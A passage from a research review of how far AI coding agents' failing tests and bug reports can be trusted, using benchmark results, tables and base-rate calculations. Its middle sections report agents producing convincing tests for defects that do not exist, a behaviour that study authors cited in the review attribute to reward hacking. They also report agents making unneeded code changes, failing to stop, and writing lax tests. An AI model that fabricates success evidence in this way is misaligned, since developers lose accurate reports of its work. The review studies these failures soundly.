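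Another 158 were misimplementations, in which the test ran but used the wrong input, steps or assertion. One Astropy issue was about a crash that occurred while the library was identifying a file's format. The test required an empty list of formats after the repair, although a list of valid formats would also have been correct. In a test for the plotting library Matplotlib, the model replaced the drawing function to check whether the program called it, but it should have checked the picture.

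Only 19 were misunderstandings of the requirement. For one Django issue, the model ignored the need to use Django's migrations, the scripts that change a database's structure, and so tested the wrong situation.

The study used two small models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, and the weaker GPT-4o-mini accounts for many of the mechanical problems. With that model, 180 of OpenHands' 196 tests were unsuccessful, 81 of them because of the environment. The combined results for both tools show how the mix changed with the stronger model.

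| Model | Unsuccessful tests | Mechanical | Misimplementation | Misunderstanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 208 | 137 (66%) | 67 (32%) | 4 (2%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 227 | 121 (53%) | 91 (40%) | 15 (7%) |

GPT-5-mini had more failures than GPT-4o-mini, but it also wrote far more tests, so the larger number does not mean that it was worse. A smaller share of its failures were mechanical. On the Django migrations issue, for example, GPT-4o-mini's test stopped at a missing module, while GPT-5-mini's got past that stage but tested the wrong thing.

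If this trend continues with stronger models, their remaining mistakes will be harder to spot. A missing module is obvious from the error message, but a test that fails at a wrong assertion looks like a good one. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the ripgrep test, from a later study with newer models, also failed at a wrong assertion.

### Why these scores do not measure reliability

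The success rate on these benchmarks measures how often a system produces a working test when the defect is real. Someone who receives a failing test from a reviewer instead needs to know how likely the defect is to be real, given that the test fails. The benchmarks cannot measure this because they include no false reports, so a system that would produce a failing test for any report, true or false, would not score lower for it.

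Some issues in Multi-SWT-Bench are requests for new features rather than reports of defects. A test for a missing feature fails until someone writes the feature. This still counts as a success, since the project's developers agreed to make the change. A reviewer that treated its own idea for a feature as a defect could produce the same kind of failure even though nobody had agreed to the change.

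Benchmark grading also relies on the reference fix, which a reviewer does not have. The fix makes it possible to identify which failing tests were wrong, and for Claude Opus 5 it ruled out the submissions for about a quarter of the issues where a test had failed. A reviewer would have handed over those tests along with the others. Checking tests against the fix is also imperfect. The second Express test failed because the developers had handled only functions declared as asynchronous, and a broader fix would have let it pass. A test can also meet the fail-to-pass criterion and still be too weak to catch an incomplete repair.

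Finally, a model may have been trained on the answers. The issues, fixes and developers' tests in SWT-Bench are public, and most are older than the models. Mündler and colleagues found that GPT-4 wrote a fail-to-pass test for 8.4% of issues from before the end of its training data and 4.8% of later ones, but the samples were too small to rule out chance. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI said in February 2026 that the set of issues behind SWT-Bench Verified had lost its value as a measure of coding ability, partly because models had been trained on some of the problems.

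WitnessGym reduces this risk because its bugs are new, but doesn't remove it entirely. The researchers emptied tests from existing projects, and a model that had memorized one of those tests could reproduce it.

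## How often do models write a failing test for a defect that does not exist?

Ordinary coding agents usually write a failing test even when the defect does not exist. In the AnyPoC study, Claude Code wrote a test for 92 of 96 false reports, and Codex for 82. AnyPoC, which runs on the same two agents, reduced these numbers to 14 with Claude Code and 4 with Codex, but it also produced no test for about a third of the real defects.

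### AnyPoC's experiment with true and false reports

Bug-reproduction benchmarks contain only real defects, so Zhao and colleagues assembled their own set of 96 true and 96 false reports on seven large systems: Chromium, Firefox, OpenSSL, FFmpeg, SQLite, Wasmtime and Redis. Half of the reports came from their own model-based bug reporter, which had written 1,214 reports on these systems by 10 February 2026. From these, they took all 48 reports known to be true and a random 48 that AnyPoC had rejected, and checked by hand that the rejected ones were false. The other 96 reports came from people, through the projects' public bug trackers. Developers had confirmed 48 and rejected 48.

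Each agent received one report at a time, along with the system's source code and a working copy of the program. Its instructions were to write a valid test or say that this was impossible, so even the plain agents could decline. The researchers then judged every test by hand. A valid test had to trigger the bug in the real system and show concrete evidence of it, such as an alarm from an error detector or a difference between two runs.

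| Agent | True reports: valid test | True reports: invalid test | True reports: no test | False reports: test | False reports: no test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.5) | 43 | 51 | 2 | 92 | 4 |
| AnyPoC with Claude Code | 62 | 6 | 28 | 14 | 82 |
| Codex (GPT-5.2-Codex) | 47 | 40 | 9 | 82 | 14 |
| AnyPoC with Codex | 61 | 2 | 33 | 4 | 92 |

Plain Claude Code rejected 4% of the false reports, and plain Codex rejected 15%. AnyPoC rejected 85% when it ran on Claude Code and 96% when it ran on Codex. It also wrote more valid tests for the true reports than the plain agents did. But it gave up on 28 true reports in one version and 33 in the other, and a developer who read only the reports that came with a test would miss those defects.

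AnyPoC costs about twice as much per report as the agent it runs on, so the researchers also compared it with Claude Code at a similar price. They ran Claude Code twice on all 192 reports, which cost $4.67 per report, against $5.02 for AnyPoC. The second run raised the number of true reports with a valid test from 43 to 56, still short of AnyPoC's 62. It did nothing to separate valid tests from invalid ones, so someone would have to check all 366 tests from the two runs to find the 82 valid ones. AnyPoC produced 82 tests, of which 62 were valid.

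### What the invalid tests look like

Zhao and colleagues describe three kinds of invalid test. The first is a stand-alone program that imitates the system without running it. A model that suspects a few lines of a browser's code might copy them into a small program and make that program crash. The crash is real, but the browser may check its input before it reaches those lines.

The second kind runs the real system in a way that normal use would not. It may call private functions, supply impossible data or need a strange configuration. Suppose the alleged defect is that `average_loss` fails on a text with no tokens, and the test calls it with two empty lists. If the pipeline discards empty texts earlier, the failure can never affect a result.

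The third kind stops with an error unrelated to the alleged bug, such as a missing library, and is usually easy to spot. The study does not count the three kinds separately, so it is unclear how many of Claude Code's 92 tests for false reports would have misled a careful reader.

The rule about private functions is stricter than some projects would want. A test that calls an internal function is invalid if the bug can also be triggered through the public interface. The padding test calls an internal function directly, and most developers would probably be happy to have it. Some of the plain agents' invalid tests for true reports may also have been useful. This does not affect the results for false reports, where no test can be valid.

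A test can also run the real code on realistic inputs and still assert the wrong behaviour. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) defines a false-alarm test as one that fails on bug-free code because it asserts behaviour that the model invented. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, give an example from Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages. Because the library's `LookupDict` type is built on Python's dictionary type, their agent tested whether it behaved like a dictionary and found that it did not. A user had made the same complaint in 2022, and the maintainer had replied that `LookupDict` was not meant to behave like a dictionary.

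In another case, the agent tested whether a date library's Easter function always returned a Sunday. For the Julian calendar, it sometimes returned another day. The maintainers said this was intended because the function mixes two calendar systems, but they agreed it was confusing.

For these reasons, *PROBE* (2026), a study of the bugs that coding agents find, instructs its judges not to confirm a finding on the basis of a working proof of concept alone. The finding must also pass a separate check of reachability and behaviour.

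### Why agents rarely decline

Zhao and colleagues attribute failing tests for nonexistent defects to reward hacking, in which a model produces something that looks successful instead of doing the task. Training rewards models for results that appear to succeed, and a plausible test looks more like success than a refusal to write one.

Experiments on bug fixing give more direct evidence about the cause. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave agents the bug reports for 200 real issues after applying the developers' fixes. The right response was to leave the program alone, although agents could add tests or documentation. The five models tested changed the program unnecessarily in 35% to 65% of cases. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, ran a smaller version of this experiment on four models and found unnecessary changes in 60% to 90% of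 runs.

The agents could often detect that a bug was already fixed, but they needed to be told that changing nothing counted as success. When Gloaguen and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reproduce the issue before fixing it, the model detected in 79.5% of runs that the bug was already fixed. It left the program alone in only 65.5%, about the same as without the instruction. They then added a sentence telling it to report the fact and change nothing if the issue was no longer present. With that sentence, it left the program alone in 80.5% of runs, although it detected the fix hardly more often. The same sentence helped GPT-5.4 mini even more, while giving that model more time to think made no significant difference.

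This instruction also made agents more likely to leave real defects unfixed. On 150 issues where the program contained an incomplete fix, Sonnet wrongly made no change in 71% of runs without the instruction and 81% with it. For GPT-5.4 mini, the rate rose from 77% to 94%. AnyPoC's two versions show a similar trade-off.

Being allowed to decline cannot fully explain AnyPoC's results, because the plain agents were allowed to as well. AnyPoC also separates the decision from writing the test, with an analyser that assesses the report beforehand and a checker that reruns the test afterwards. The analyser made most of the rejections, but this does not show how necessary it is, because the later steps might have rejected the same reports without it.

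Newer models also benefit from an explicit way to stop. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave eight frontier models repair tasks that they could not finish without outside help. In nearly every run that needed help, the model gathered enough evidence to show this, yet in 34% it carried on until the budget ran out. When the researchers added a tool for asking for help, that share fell to 7%.

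### What a test is worth when most reports are false

AnyPoC's experiment used equal numbers of true and false reports, but a reviewer's false reports can far outnumber the true ones. In AnyPoC's bug-finding campaign, only about 4.5% of the roughly 2,700 reports led to the discovery of a new bug. Suppose a reviewer writes 1,000 reports, of which 50 are real, a base rate of 5%.

AnyPoC with Codex produced a test for 63 of the 96 true reports, counting both valid and invalid tests. At that rate, the 50 real defects would yield

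50 × 63/96 ≈ 33 tests.

It produced a test for 4 of the 96 false reports, so the 950 false ones would yield

950 × 4/96 ≈ 40 tests.

The share of tests that concern a real defect is therefore

33 / (33 + 40) ≈ 45%.

More than half of the tests would be for defects that do not exist, even though the system rejects 96% of false reports, because there are nineteen false reports for every true one. The same calculation for the other systems gives these results.

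| System | Tests for the 50 real defects | Tests for the 950 false reports | Share that concern a real defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnyPoC with Codex | 33 | 40 | 45% |
| AnyPoC with Claude Code | 35 | 139 | 20% |
| Codex | 45 | 811 | 5% |
| Claude Code | 49 | 910 | 5% |

A report has a 5% chance of being real before the reader sees a test, and the chance is still about 5% after plain Claude Code supplies one, so the test is almost no evidence that the defect exists. Even when the defect is real, most of Claude Code's tests would be invalid. Only about 22 of its 959 tests would properly demonstrate a bug, compared with 32 of the 73 tests from AnyPoC with Codex.

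The calculation can be written more generally in terms of odds. If *t* is the share of true reports that get a test and *f* is the share of false reports that get one, then

odds after seeing a test = odds before × *t*/*f*.

*t*/*f* is 63/4, or about 16, for AnyPoC with Codex, about 5 for AnyPoC with Claude Code, and 1.02 for plain Claude Code. If half of a reviewer's critiques were right, 94% of the tests from AnyPoC with Codex would concern real defects, compared with 83% from AnyPoC with Claude Code and 51% from plain Claude Code, which is close to the base rate of 50%. These shares also depend on how often the reviewer is right, so making the reviewer more accurate can raise them as much as making the test writer stricter.

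The 45% is rough because it depends on only four tests written for false reports. The 95% confidence interval for 4 out of 96 is about 1.6% to 10.2%, so the share of tests that concern real defects could be from 25% to 68%.

AnyPoC with Codex would also produce no test for about 17 of the 50 real defects. Those 17 would make up about 2% of the roughly 927 reports without a test, and few people would search through those reports by hand.

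### Did the choice of reports favour AnyPoC?

Half of the false reports were ones that AnyPoC had rejected during the campaign. Any false report that AnyPoC had wrongly accepted could not enter the sample, which gives it an advantage. The model-written true reports came from the same campaign, where the researchers relied on AnyPoC to find the real bugs, so real bugs that it could not reproduce may also be missing. The human-written reports have neither problem. The table shows the two sources separately, and each number is based on 48 reports.

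| System | Valid tests, true reports by model | Valid tests, true reports by people | Tests, false reports by model | Tests, false reports by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 26 | 17 | 47 | 45 |
| AnyPoC with Claude Code | 38 | 24 | 6 | 8 |
| Codex | 23 | 24 | 42 | 40 |
| AnyPoC with Codex | 35 | 26 | 3 | 1 |

Given false bug reports written by people, AnyPoC produced a test for 17% of them with Claude Code and 2% with Codex. Without AnyPoC, Claude Code produced a test for 94% and Codex for 83%. AnyPoC's ability to reject false reports therefore does not seem to depend on the favourable sample.

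AnyPoC's results on true reports look less secure. It produced no test for 19 of the 48 true reports written by people when it ran on Claude Code, and for 21 when it ran on Codex, compared with 9 and 12 of the true reports written by models. With Codex, it wrote only two more valid tests for people's reports than the plain agent did, and its main advantage there was producing no test when none was warranted. The sampling may not explain all of the drop on people's reports, since plain Claude Code also did worse on them, and they may describe harder bugs.

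When the calculation for 1,000 reports uses the rates from people's reports, 59% of the tests from AnyPoC with Codex are for real defects, compared with 16% with Claude Code. The 59% is based on a single test for a false report, and a second such test would have lowered it to 42%. People tend to file a report after seeing something go wrong, so their mistakes may differ from those of a model that misreads code.

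Another possible weakness is that the agents, which needed internet access for documentation, could also have used it to find working tests or discussions of the bugs. Two of the researchers read all the agents' runs and found no cheating, though they acknowledge that an agent could have hidden it in a complex script.

### Measurements from other systems

Newer models have replaced both models in this experiment. Later studies measure somewhat different things, but they also find that many failing tests do not reveal a real defect.

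Two of the studies use property-based tests, which check a general rule on many generated inputs. For a sorting function, the rule might be that the output contains the same items as the input. In an early study, Maaz and colleagues used an agent running Claude Opus 4.1 to search 100 Python packages. It wrote 984 bug reports, each based on a failing test. The researchers excluded the fifth of the reports that the model had scored lowest, then reviewed 50 of the rest. They judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% to be both valid and worth reporting. The two reviewers often disagreed at first, which suggests that some cases were hard to judge even with a failing test.

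In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent with the much newer Claude Opus 5 on ten programs, including the machine-learning library PyTorch, the database PostgreSQL and the compiler Clang. Its tests failed in 627 distinct ways. The researchers sampled 30 failures, of which 9 revealed real bugs (30%, confidence interval 17% to 48%). For a simpler system that never runs its own tests, 4 of 30 failures revealed real bugs.

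The newer model is not necessarily worse at writing correct tests. Most of the ten programs take input in their own language, such as a database query language, which makes correct tests harder to write. The researchers also ran the finished tests for half an hour per program and sampled from all the failures, whereas the earlier study sampled only failures that the agent had reported as bugs.

*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for tests that pass on the existing code and fail on a proposed change. Such a failure shows that the change altered the program's behaviour, but that may be deliberate. After models and people screened the failures, the team asked engineers about 41 of them, and 8 (19.5%) turned out to be real bugs.

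The Meta team also examined 600 such tests by hand to learn what causes false alarms. Models often made mistakes in mocks, the stand-ins that a test uses for other parts of a program. Other tests required items to be in a particular order or a function to run a certain number of times, though neither was guaranteed. Some failed only because the software that runs the tests had crashed.

Evident, a system described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026), has a model write the code needed to run a program analyser on the suspicious function instead of producing a failing test. With GPT-5.5, it filtered out 102 of 160 false alarms and kept all 40 confirmed bugs. Applied to 1,000 reports with 50 real ones, those rates would keep all 50 along with about 344 false ones, so 13% of the remaining reports would be real. Both versions of AnyPoC achieve a higher share, but AnyPoC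 would miss about 15 of the 50.

The most encouraging result comes from *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026), in which agents checked 35,849 functions that public datasets label as vulnerable to attack. These datasets often label a function as vulnerable merely because a security fix changed it, so many of the labels are wrong. The agents confirmed 57% of the labels by triggering the fault, corrected 19% and left 22% undecided. Zhang and Chen then reviewed a random sample without seeing the agents' decisions, and agreed with 90% to 92% of the confirmations.

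Those agents had two advantages over a reviewer. Real vulnerabilities were common in the datasets. An earlier audit found them in 39 of 100 functions sampled from one dataset and 65 of 100 from another. The agents also had the developers' fix, so they could run each trigger on the repaired program.

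## What does a failing test prove?

A failing test proves that one run of the code gave a different result from the one the test required. It does not prove that the result was wrong. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) separates the two with a pair of definitions. A weak catching test *t* is any test that fails on the present version *R* of a program. A strong catching test fails and also ought to:

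StrongCatching(*t*, *R*) ⇔ Fails(*t*, *R*) and Oracle(*t*, *R*) = fail.

In this formula, "oracle" means the correct verdict on the program, which can differ from the expected value in the test. Running *t* can establish that it fails, but no general procedure can establish that it ought to fail, so the reader has to build a case for that by checking smaller conditions.

### Five conditions for valid evidence

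| Condition | What a machine can check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The test runs the real code | Whether the suspect lines ran, and whether the test changed any project file | Whether stand-ins for other parts of the program behave realistically |
| It fails every time | Whether repeated runs give the same error | Very little |
| It fails at the assertion and not in set-up | Which line raised the error | If the project's own code crashed, whether that crash is the reported defect |
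| It uses an input the program should accept | Whether the input fits the documented types and passes the program's own validation | Whether a real user or pipeline could produce it |
| It expects the right value | Whether the value agrees with a written rule or a second program, if there is one | What the authors intended |

The padding test from the first section calls `average_loss` on two real tokens and two padding tokens, expects 3 and gets 1.5. A coverage tool, which records which lines a program runs, can confirm that the test ran the project's own function. Ten runs would all give 1.5, and the error message points to the assertion. Someone who knows the pipeline, or a log of real inputs, can show whether texts with padding ever reach the function. After these checks, the only remaining doubt is whether 3 is the correct expected value.

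Software can do much of this screening. Becker and colleagues turned the causes of false alarms they found at Meta into rules that search a test's code and error log and rate how strongly each sign points to a false alarm.

A test can pass automatic checks and still make repairs worse. In *EXECCRITIC*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) had one agent write a test for each issue and another repair the code. A program accepted a test only if it ran properly and failed cleanly on the defective code. The researchers note that such a test may still expect behaviour that is incorrect or unrelated to the issue. The repair agent fixed 61.2% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified without tests, 65.3% with tests from GPT-5.6 Sol, and 57.3% with tests from Qwen 3.5, a smaller open model. Qwen's rate of fail-to-pass tests was only 22.2%, so many of its tests led the repair agent to aim for the wrong behaviour.

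### The oracle problem

The expected value of 3 is wrong if `average_loss` is meant to divide by a fixed length, and there are sensible reasons to do so. Suppose the pipeline pads every text to four positions and then averages the per-text losses. One text has two real tokens with losses 2 and 4, and another has four real tokens with a loss of 1 each. Dividing by the number of real tokens gives 3 and 1, which average to 2. Every text then counts equally, but a token in the short text counts twice as much as a token in the long one. Dividing by the fixed length gives 1.5 and 1, which average to 1.25, and every token counts equally.

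The test meets the first four conditions under either design because the code runs the same way. Finding out which design the authors wanted requires a source outside the run, such as a comment, a formula in the paper describing the experiment, or an author's memory.

Software researchers call the difficulty of knowing what a program should do for a given input the oracle problem. The problem mostly doesn't arise for crashes. Becker and colleagues distinguish the implicit oracle, which covers errors such as crashes that are wrong under any specification, from the general oracle, which is the program's true expected behaviour. The general oracle is often vague and often unwritten. A silent fault has no implicit oracle, so a test for it depends entirely on somebody's account of the right behaviour.

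### How often models expect the wrong value

When a model writes a bad test, the expected value is often wrong. *Nexus* (2025) had GPT-4.1-nano write tests from plain descriptions of short functions, then traced each incorrect test to either its input or its expected output. On six of seven benchmarks, the expected output was at fault in 80% to 91% of the incorrect tests, and on the seventh no errors came from the input. GPT-4.1-nano is a very small model, and it had to work out the expected outputs without running any code.

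*Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on 832 real Java bugs. Each model received the defective functions and the developers' failing tests, wrote a repair, then wrote more tests for the same bug, again without running code. Only 30.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's tests were fail-to-pass, as were 34.6% of DeepSeek-R1's and 48.4% of GPT-5's.

The researchers also examined a sample of the tests by hand and found mistakes in 185. Of these, 64 did not compile and 56 passed on the defective code, so they would never mislead the reader of a failing test. Another 51 ran but failed on the developers' fix: 34 expected the wrong output or the wrong exception, 9 agreed with the model's own repair but not with the developers', and 8 stopped for unrelated reasons. Wrong expectations about the code's behaviour were therefore far more common among these 51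 tests than broken set-ups.

Models can get the expected value wrong by copying it from the code, as *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) observed. In one example, a model rejected a correct assertion that a method should return the largest possible integer, because the method's faulty code returned −2. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites later work in which tests written from faulty code detected about 14% of faults, compared with 25% otherwise. This mistake produces tests that pass, so the reviewer misses defects.

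To produce a false report with a failing test, the model must make the opposite mistake and require something that nobody asked for. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of 83 studies, found that in 44 of them, models asserted behaviour that the system does not have. Eleven studies reported oracles so strict that they reject correct behaviour, while 38 reported oracles that were too weak. According to the review, these counts show how often researchers report a problem, which may not match how often it happens.

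Sometimes a task description does not determine which value is correct. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had models review 110 solutions to short programming tasks, each classed as defective because it failed hidden tests. Reviewers from three groups of models never flagged 57 of them. Two model raters judged that in 44 of those 57, the task description did not settle the value that the hidden test expected. The share is uncertain because Dong made this comparison after seeing the results, and one of the raters was the agent that had run the experiments. Still, it suggests that some "defects" exist only because a test's author picked one of several permissible answers.

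### Running a test on three versions of the code

A benchmark resolves the question of intent by running the test on the reference fix. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, extended this to three versions of the code: the defective original, an agent's candidate repair, and the reference fix. They wanted to know what agents learn from the checks they run during a repair. For example, an agent might change a date-formatting function whose bug concerns regional settings, then check that the function returns text. The check passes, but it would also have passed before the repair.

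Xu and Wu recorded every check that GPT-5.6 Sol ran after its first edit to the program, across 643 attempts at 110 Python tasks. They separated the agent's test files from its repair so they could run the same check on each version of the program. Otherwise, many checks would have failed on the original code only because they relied on something the agent had just added. Xu and Wu used the results to assign each check one of seven evidence roles.

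| Evidence role | Result for the agent | On the defective code | On the reference fix | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug-discriminating and in line with the reference fix | pass | fail | pass | 1,007 |
| Candidate-specific | pass | fail | fail | 370 |
| Regression-only | pass | pass | pass | 1,141 |
| Misleading | pass | pass | fail | 30 |
| Diagnostic negative | no pass | any | any | 797 |
| Not comparable | pass | at least one of these two runs gave no usable result | | 370 |
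| Flaky | pass, but not when repeated on the same code | any | any | 15 |

The top four rows contain the 2,548 passing checks that Xu and Wu could compare across versions. Of these checks, 46.0% also passed on the defective code, so their passing gave the agent no information about whether it had fixed the bug. In 23.8% of the attempts without added feedback, the agent submitted a repair and all of its comparable passing checks also passed on the defective code.

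This experiment measured passing checks by repair agents. The 46.0% is not an error rate for reviewers' failing tests, because those tests fail on the defective code by definition.

The candidate-specific checks are more informative about a reviewer's position. A reviewer can write a test that fails on the current code, write a repair, and show that the test now passes. In the experiment, 1,377 checks had this pattern, and 26.9% of them failed on the reference fix. That is close to the share of bad tests that got past Echo's check against a candidate patch.

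The rate for a reviewer could be higher or lower, because Xu and Wu left out checks from before the agent's first edit, which are the ones most like a reviewer's test. An agent that has already written a repair may build details of that repair into its checks. If the developers' fix is only one of several valid repairs, a check can also fail on it without being wrong.

Xu and Wu also tried telling the agent, after each passing check, whether the check would have passed on the original code. With this feedback, 13.6% of attempts ended with no discriminating check, compared with 21.4% when the agent received only a general reminder to consider its evidence. Running the extra checks took a median of 11 seconds per attempt. The agent fixed about 66% of the bugs either way, so better evidence did not noticeably improve its repairs.

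### When a fail-to-pass test accepts a wrong repair

Even a test that passes on the reference fix may be too weak to reject a bad fix. In the padding test, both padding positions have a loss of 0. A programmer could make the test pass by dividing by the number of non-zero losses, which is 2, so the function returns 3. But a model usually computes some loss for padding tokens, and the mask exists to remove it. If the losses are [2, 4, 5, 5], the bad fix again divides by four and returns 1.5 instead of 3. A test with these losses would reject the bad fix and still accept division by `mask.sum()`.

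*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* gives an example from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. SymPy left out the brackets around denominators of the form 1/X, which changed the meaning of the printed formula. The developers corrected the rule that decides when to add brackets. A wrong repair left that rule unchanged and simplified the formula first, so that the pattern disappeared.

Three tests for this bug failed on the original code. One required the exact printed output for two formulas, and it accepted the developers' fix but rejected the wrong repair. The paper calls this test rigorous. A lax test required only that the output differ from the known wrong text, so it accepted both the fix and the wrong repair. A misaligned test required the simplified formula, so it accepted the wrong repair and rejected the developers' fix. The usual fail-to-pass criterion rules out the misaligned test but does not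 distinguish the rigorous test from the lax one.

To measure laxity, the researchers had a model write 280 variants of the reference fix for each issue, aiming for repairs that look plausible but leave the bug in place. Some variants hide the error message, some repair only part of the problem, and some return a stored answer for the one input in the test. The laxity rate of a generated test is

(variants that pass the generated test but fail the developers' test) / (all variants).

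A repair agent received each of 1,104 fail-to-pass tests, which were split into rigorous and lax groups at the median rate of about 20%. Rigorous tests raised the agent's success rate from 67.3% to 75.8%. Lax tests left it at 69.5%. Misaligned tests, which are not fail-to-pass, lowered it from 44.5% to 40.9%.

Lax tests are also common when one agent writes both the test and the repair. On 433 issues, such an agent produced 166 wrong repairs, and 80 of them came with a fail-to-pass test. Those tests were good evidence that the bug existed but poor evidence that the agent had fixed it. A lax test is therefore acceptable for checking whether a reviewer's critique is true, but passing it is not enough reason to merge a repair.

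The paper's system, CoHarden, makes tests stricter without using the reference fix. An agent writes a test before attempting any repair, so that the repair cannot influence it. In each later round, the agent writes a repair and an updated test, and a model produces up to 12 faulty variants of that repair. CoHarden runs the variants against the new test and the previous one. If more than 20% of them pass the new test but fail the previous one, the new test is less strict, so CoHarden returns to the original test and tells the agent which variants wrongly passed. The process stops after a successful update or after five rounds.

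With GPT-5-mini, CoHarden repaired 69.4% of the issues, compared with 61.4% for an agent that wrote tests and repairs together without this process. But hardening also made some tests wrong, and the share of fail-to-pass tests dropped from 83.3% for the original tests to 78.9% at the end. Each added requirement can exclude a bad repair, but it can also enforce behavior the developers never intended. A reviewer who only needs to demonstrate a defect has reason to keep the test simple, and to harden it later if it will be used to judge repairs.

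### What can replace the reference fix for a new suspicion

For a newly suspected defect, a reviewer can run the test against a candidate fix, as Echo does. Ideally, the fix is the smallest change that would correct the alleged fault. In the padding example, the reviewer would only replace `len(losses)` with `mask.sum()`. If the test then passes, the divisor caused the failure, and the reader can see which change in behaviour the reviewer is proposing.

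A candidate fix cannot confirm that a test's expected value is correct, because it can share the test's mistakes. In *Beyond Fail-to-Pass*, when one agent wrote both the test and the fix, both were wrong for 19.9% of issues, compared with the 10.6% expected if the mistakes were independent. Tao and colleagues try to reduce this problem by having a separate agent write the test without seeing the fix, and by not letting the repair agent change the test. They acknowledge that the two agents can still misunderstand the issue in the same way.

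When a calculation is well defined, an independent implementation can supply the expected value. A reviewer could, for instance, check a project's hand-written statistical function against an established library. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, examined how far to trust this approach on programming-contest tasks, which have many accepted solutions. They first treated one accepted program's output as the right answer, and a method that altered existing test inputs seemed to improve the detection of faulty programs by 11 to 13 percentage points. When they kept only the tests on which the other accepted programs agreed, the change in detection was between −1.5 and 2.2 points.

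Most of the lost tests had inputs that the task did not allow. If a task specifies a list of at least one number, programs can do anything with an empty list, so a difference between them on that input reveals no bug. Two doctoral students examined 300 of the disputed inputs without knowing how the programs had behaved. By their joint judgement, an estimated 94.4% of such inputs were invalid and 3.6% were valid. When two implementations disagree, the input should therefore be checked before concluding that either program is wrong. Agreement doesn't prove that the programs are right, since several programmers can make the same mistake. In the padding example, a library function for masked averages would return 3, which shows what a masked average is but not whether the authors wanted one.

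A documented rule comes closest to stating intent. If the description of `average_loss` reads "mean loss per real token", the expected value of 3 follows from it, and the fixed-length reading is no longer plausible. Ideally, the reviewer should derive the value from the rule without looking at the code, to avoid copying the code's behaviour. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (Ma and Eisty, 2026) had models do this with written business requirements. The resulting oracles agreed more closely with the requirements than with the program's actual behaviour, which a reviewer needs in order to find where the two differ.

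Documentation can also be out of date, contradict itself or not cover the case. Even reference answers prepared by experts are not always reliable. Dong cites an audit of SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems. The audit found contradictory instructions, answers nobody could reproduce, and tolerances so tight that the tests rejected correct solutions.

If no rule exists, the reviewer has to ask the author, and the form of the question matters because an assertion can look right and still be wrong. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), whose title states its finding, gives the example of a model's assertion for a function that checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than some threshold. The assertion was supposed to avoid comparing a number with itself, but it skipped every pair of equal numbers. It would reject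 a correct function whenever the only close pair was two identical values.

Becker and colleagues found that engineers could answer much faster when the message described the change in behaviour and asked whether it was intended than when it showed them a test to debug. For the padding test, the reviewer could ask, "For a text with two real tokens and two padding tokens, `average_loss` divides by four. Is that what you want?"

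## Are the defects found this way the ones that matter?

A reported bug can be real but not worth fixing. The developer of `average_loss` might agree that the function should divide by the number of real tokens and still leave it unchanged, because the pipeline's texts rarely contain padding. In *PROBE*, judges accepted about 85% of the bugs that coding agents reported, but fewer than 9% of any model's findings matched a bug that maintainers fixed over the following 18 months.

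### What agents reported and what maintainers fixed

Researchers at LogicStar and ETH Zurich, which also developed SWT-Bench, built the benchmark from 20 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects. They took each project as it stood on 1 January 2025 and used models to search the next 18 months of changes for bug fixes. They kept the 2,457 bugs that already existed in the January code. The list contains some errors. The researchers checked 100 entries by hand and rejected 12.

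Ten models then audited the January code. An agent that audited each project in one session reported fewer than 100 bugs across all 20, so the researchers split the code into 740 groups of files and ran a separate session on each. Each session was given a description of the project and excerpts from related code. Another model compared the reported bugs with those the maintainers had fixed, and counted a match if fixing one would also fix the other.

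In the table, recall is the share of the 2,457 bugs that a model found, and precision is the share of its findings that match one of those bugs. The last column comes from a sample of 100 findings per model.

| Model | Findings | Recall | Precision | Judged valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6,675 | 16.9% | 6.7% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5,019 | 15.2% | 8.1% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2,774 | 7.6% | 7.0% | 89% |
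| Muse Spark 1.3 | 8,372 | 15.9% | 4.8% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3,472 | 7.9% | 5.8% | 64% |

GPT-5.6 Sol with more time to think had the highest recall, at 20.8%. Stronger models and those given more time to think found more of the maintainers' bugs mainly because they reported more bugs overall, so precision hardly changed. To limit the cost, the researchers ran Claude Opus 5 on only five projects, where it did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol.

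Two models judged whether each sampled finding was valid, and two others also judged it if the first two disagreed. The models were told to build a proof of concept that reached the bug the way a real user would. They confirmed 84% of the findings that matched no fix. One of the researchers also graded 180 findings without seeing the models' verdicts, and agreed with them on 93% of the 131 where both reached a conclusion.

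The 85% may still be somewhat high. In all nine disagreements, the judges accepted a finding that the researcher rejected. The researcher was unsure about 43 findings and accepted 103 of the other 137, or 75%.

### The most a perfect reviewer could score

Part of the low precision comes from the 18-month limit, because maintainers go on fixing old bugs for years. The researchers fitted three curves to the pace of repairs. They estimate that maintainers would fix at least 5,195 of the January bugs within five years, and up to 9,389 within ten. A perfect reviewer that reported exactly those bugs would still match only the 2,457 fixed so far, so its precision would be between

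2,457 / 9,389 ≈ 26% and 2,457 / 5,195 ≈ 47%.

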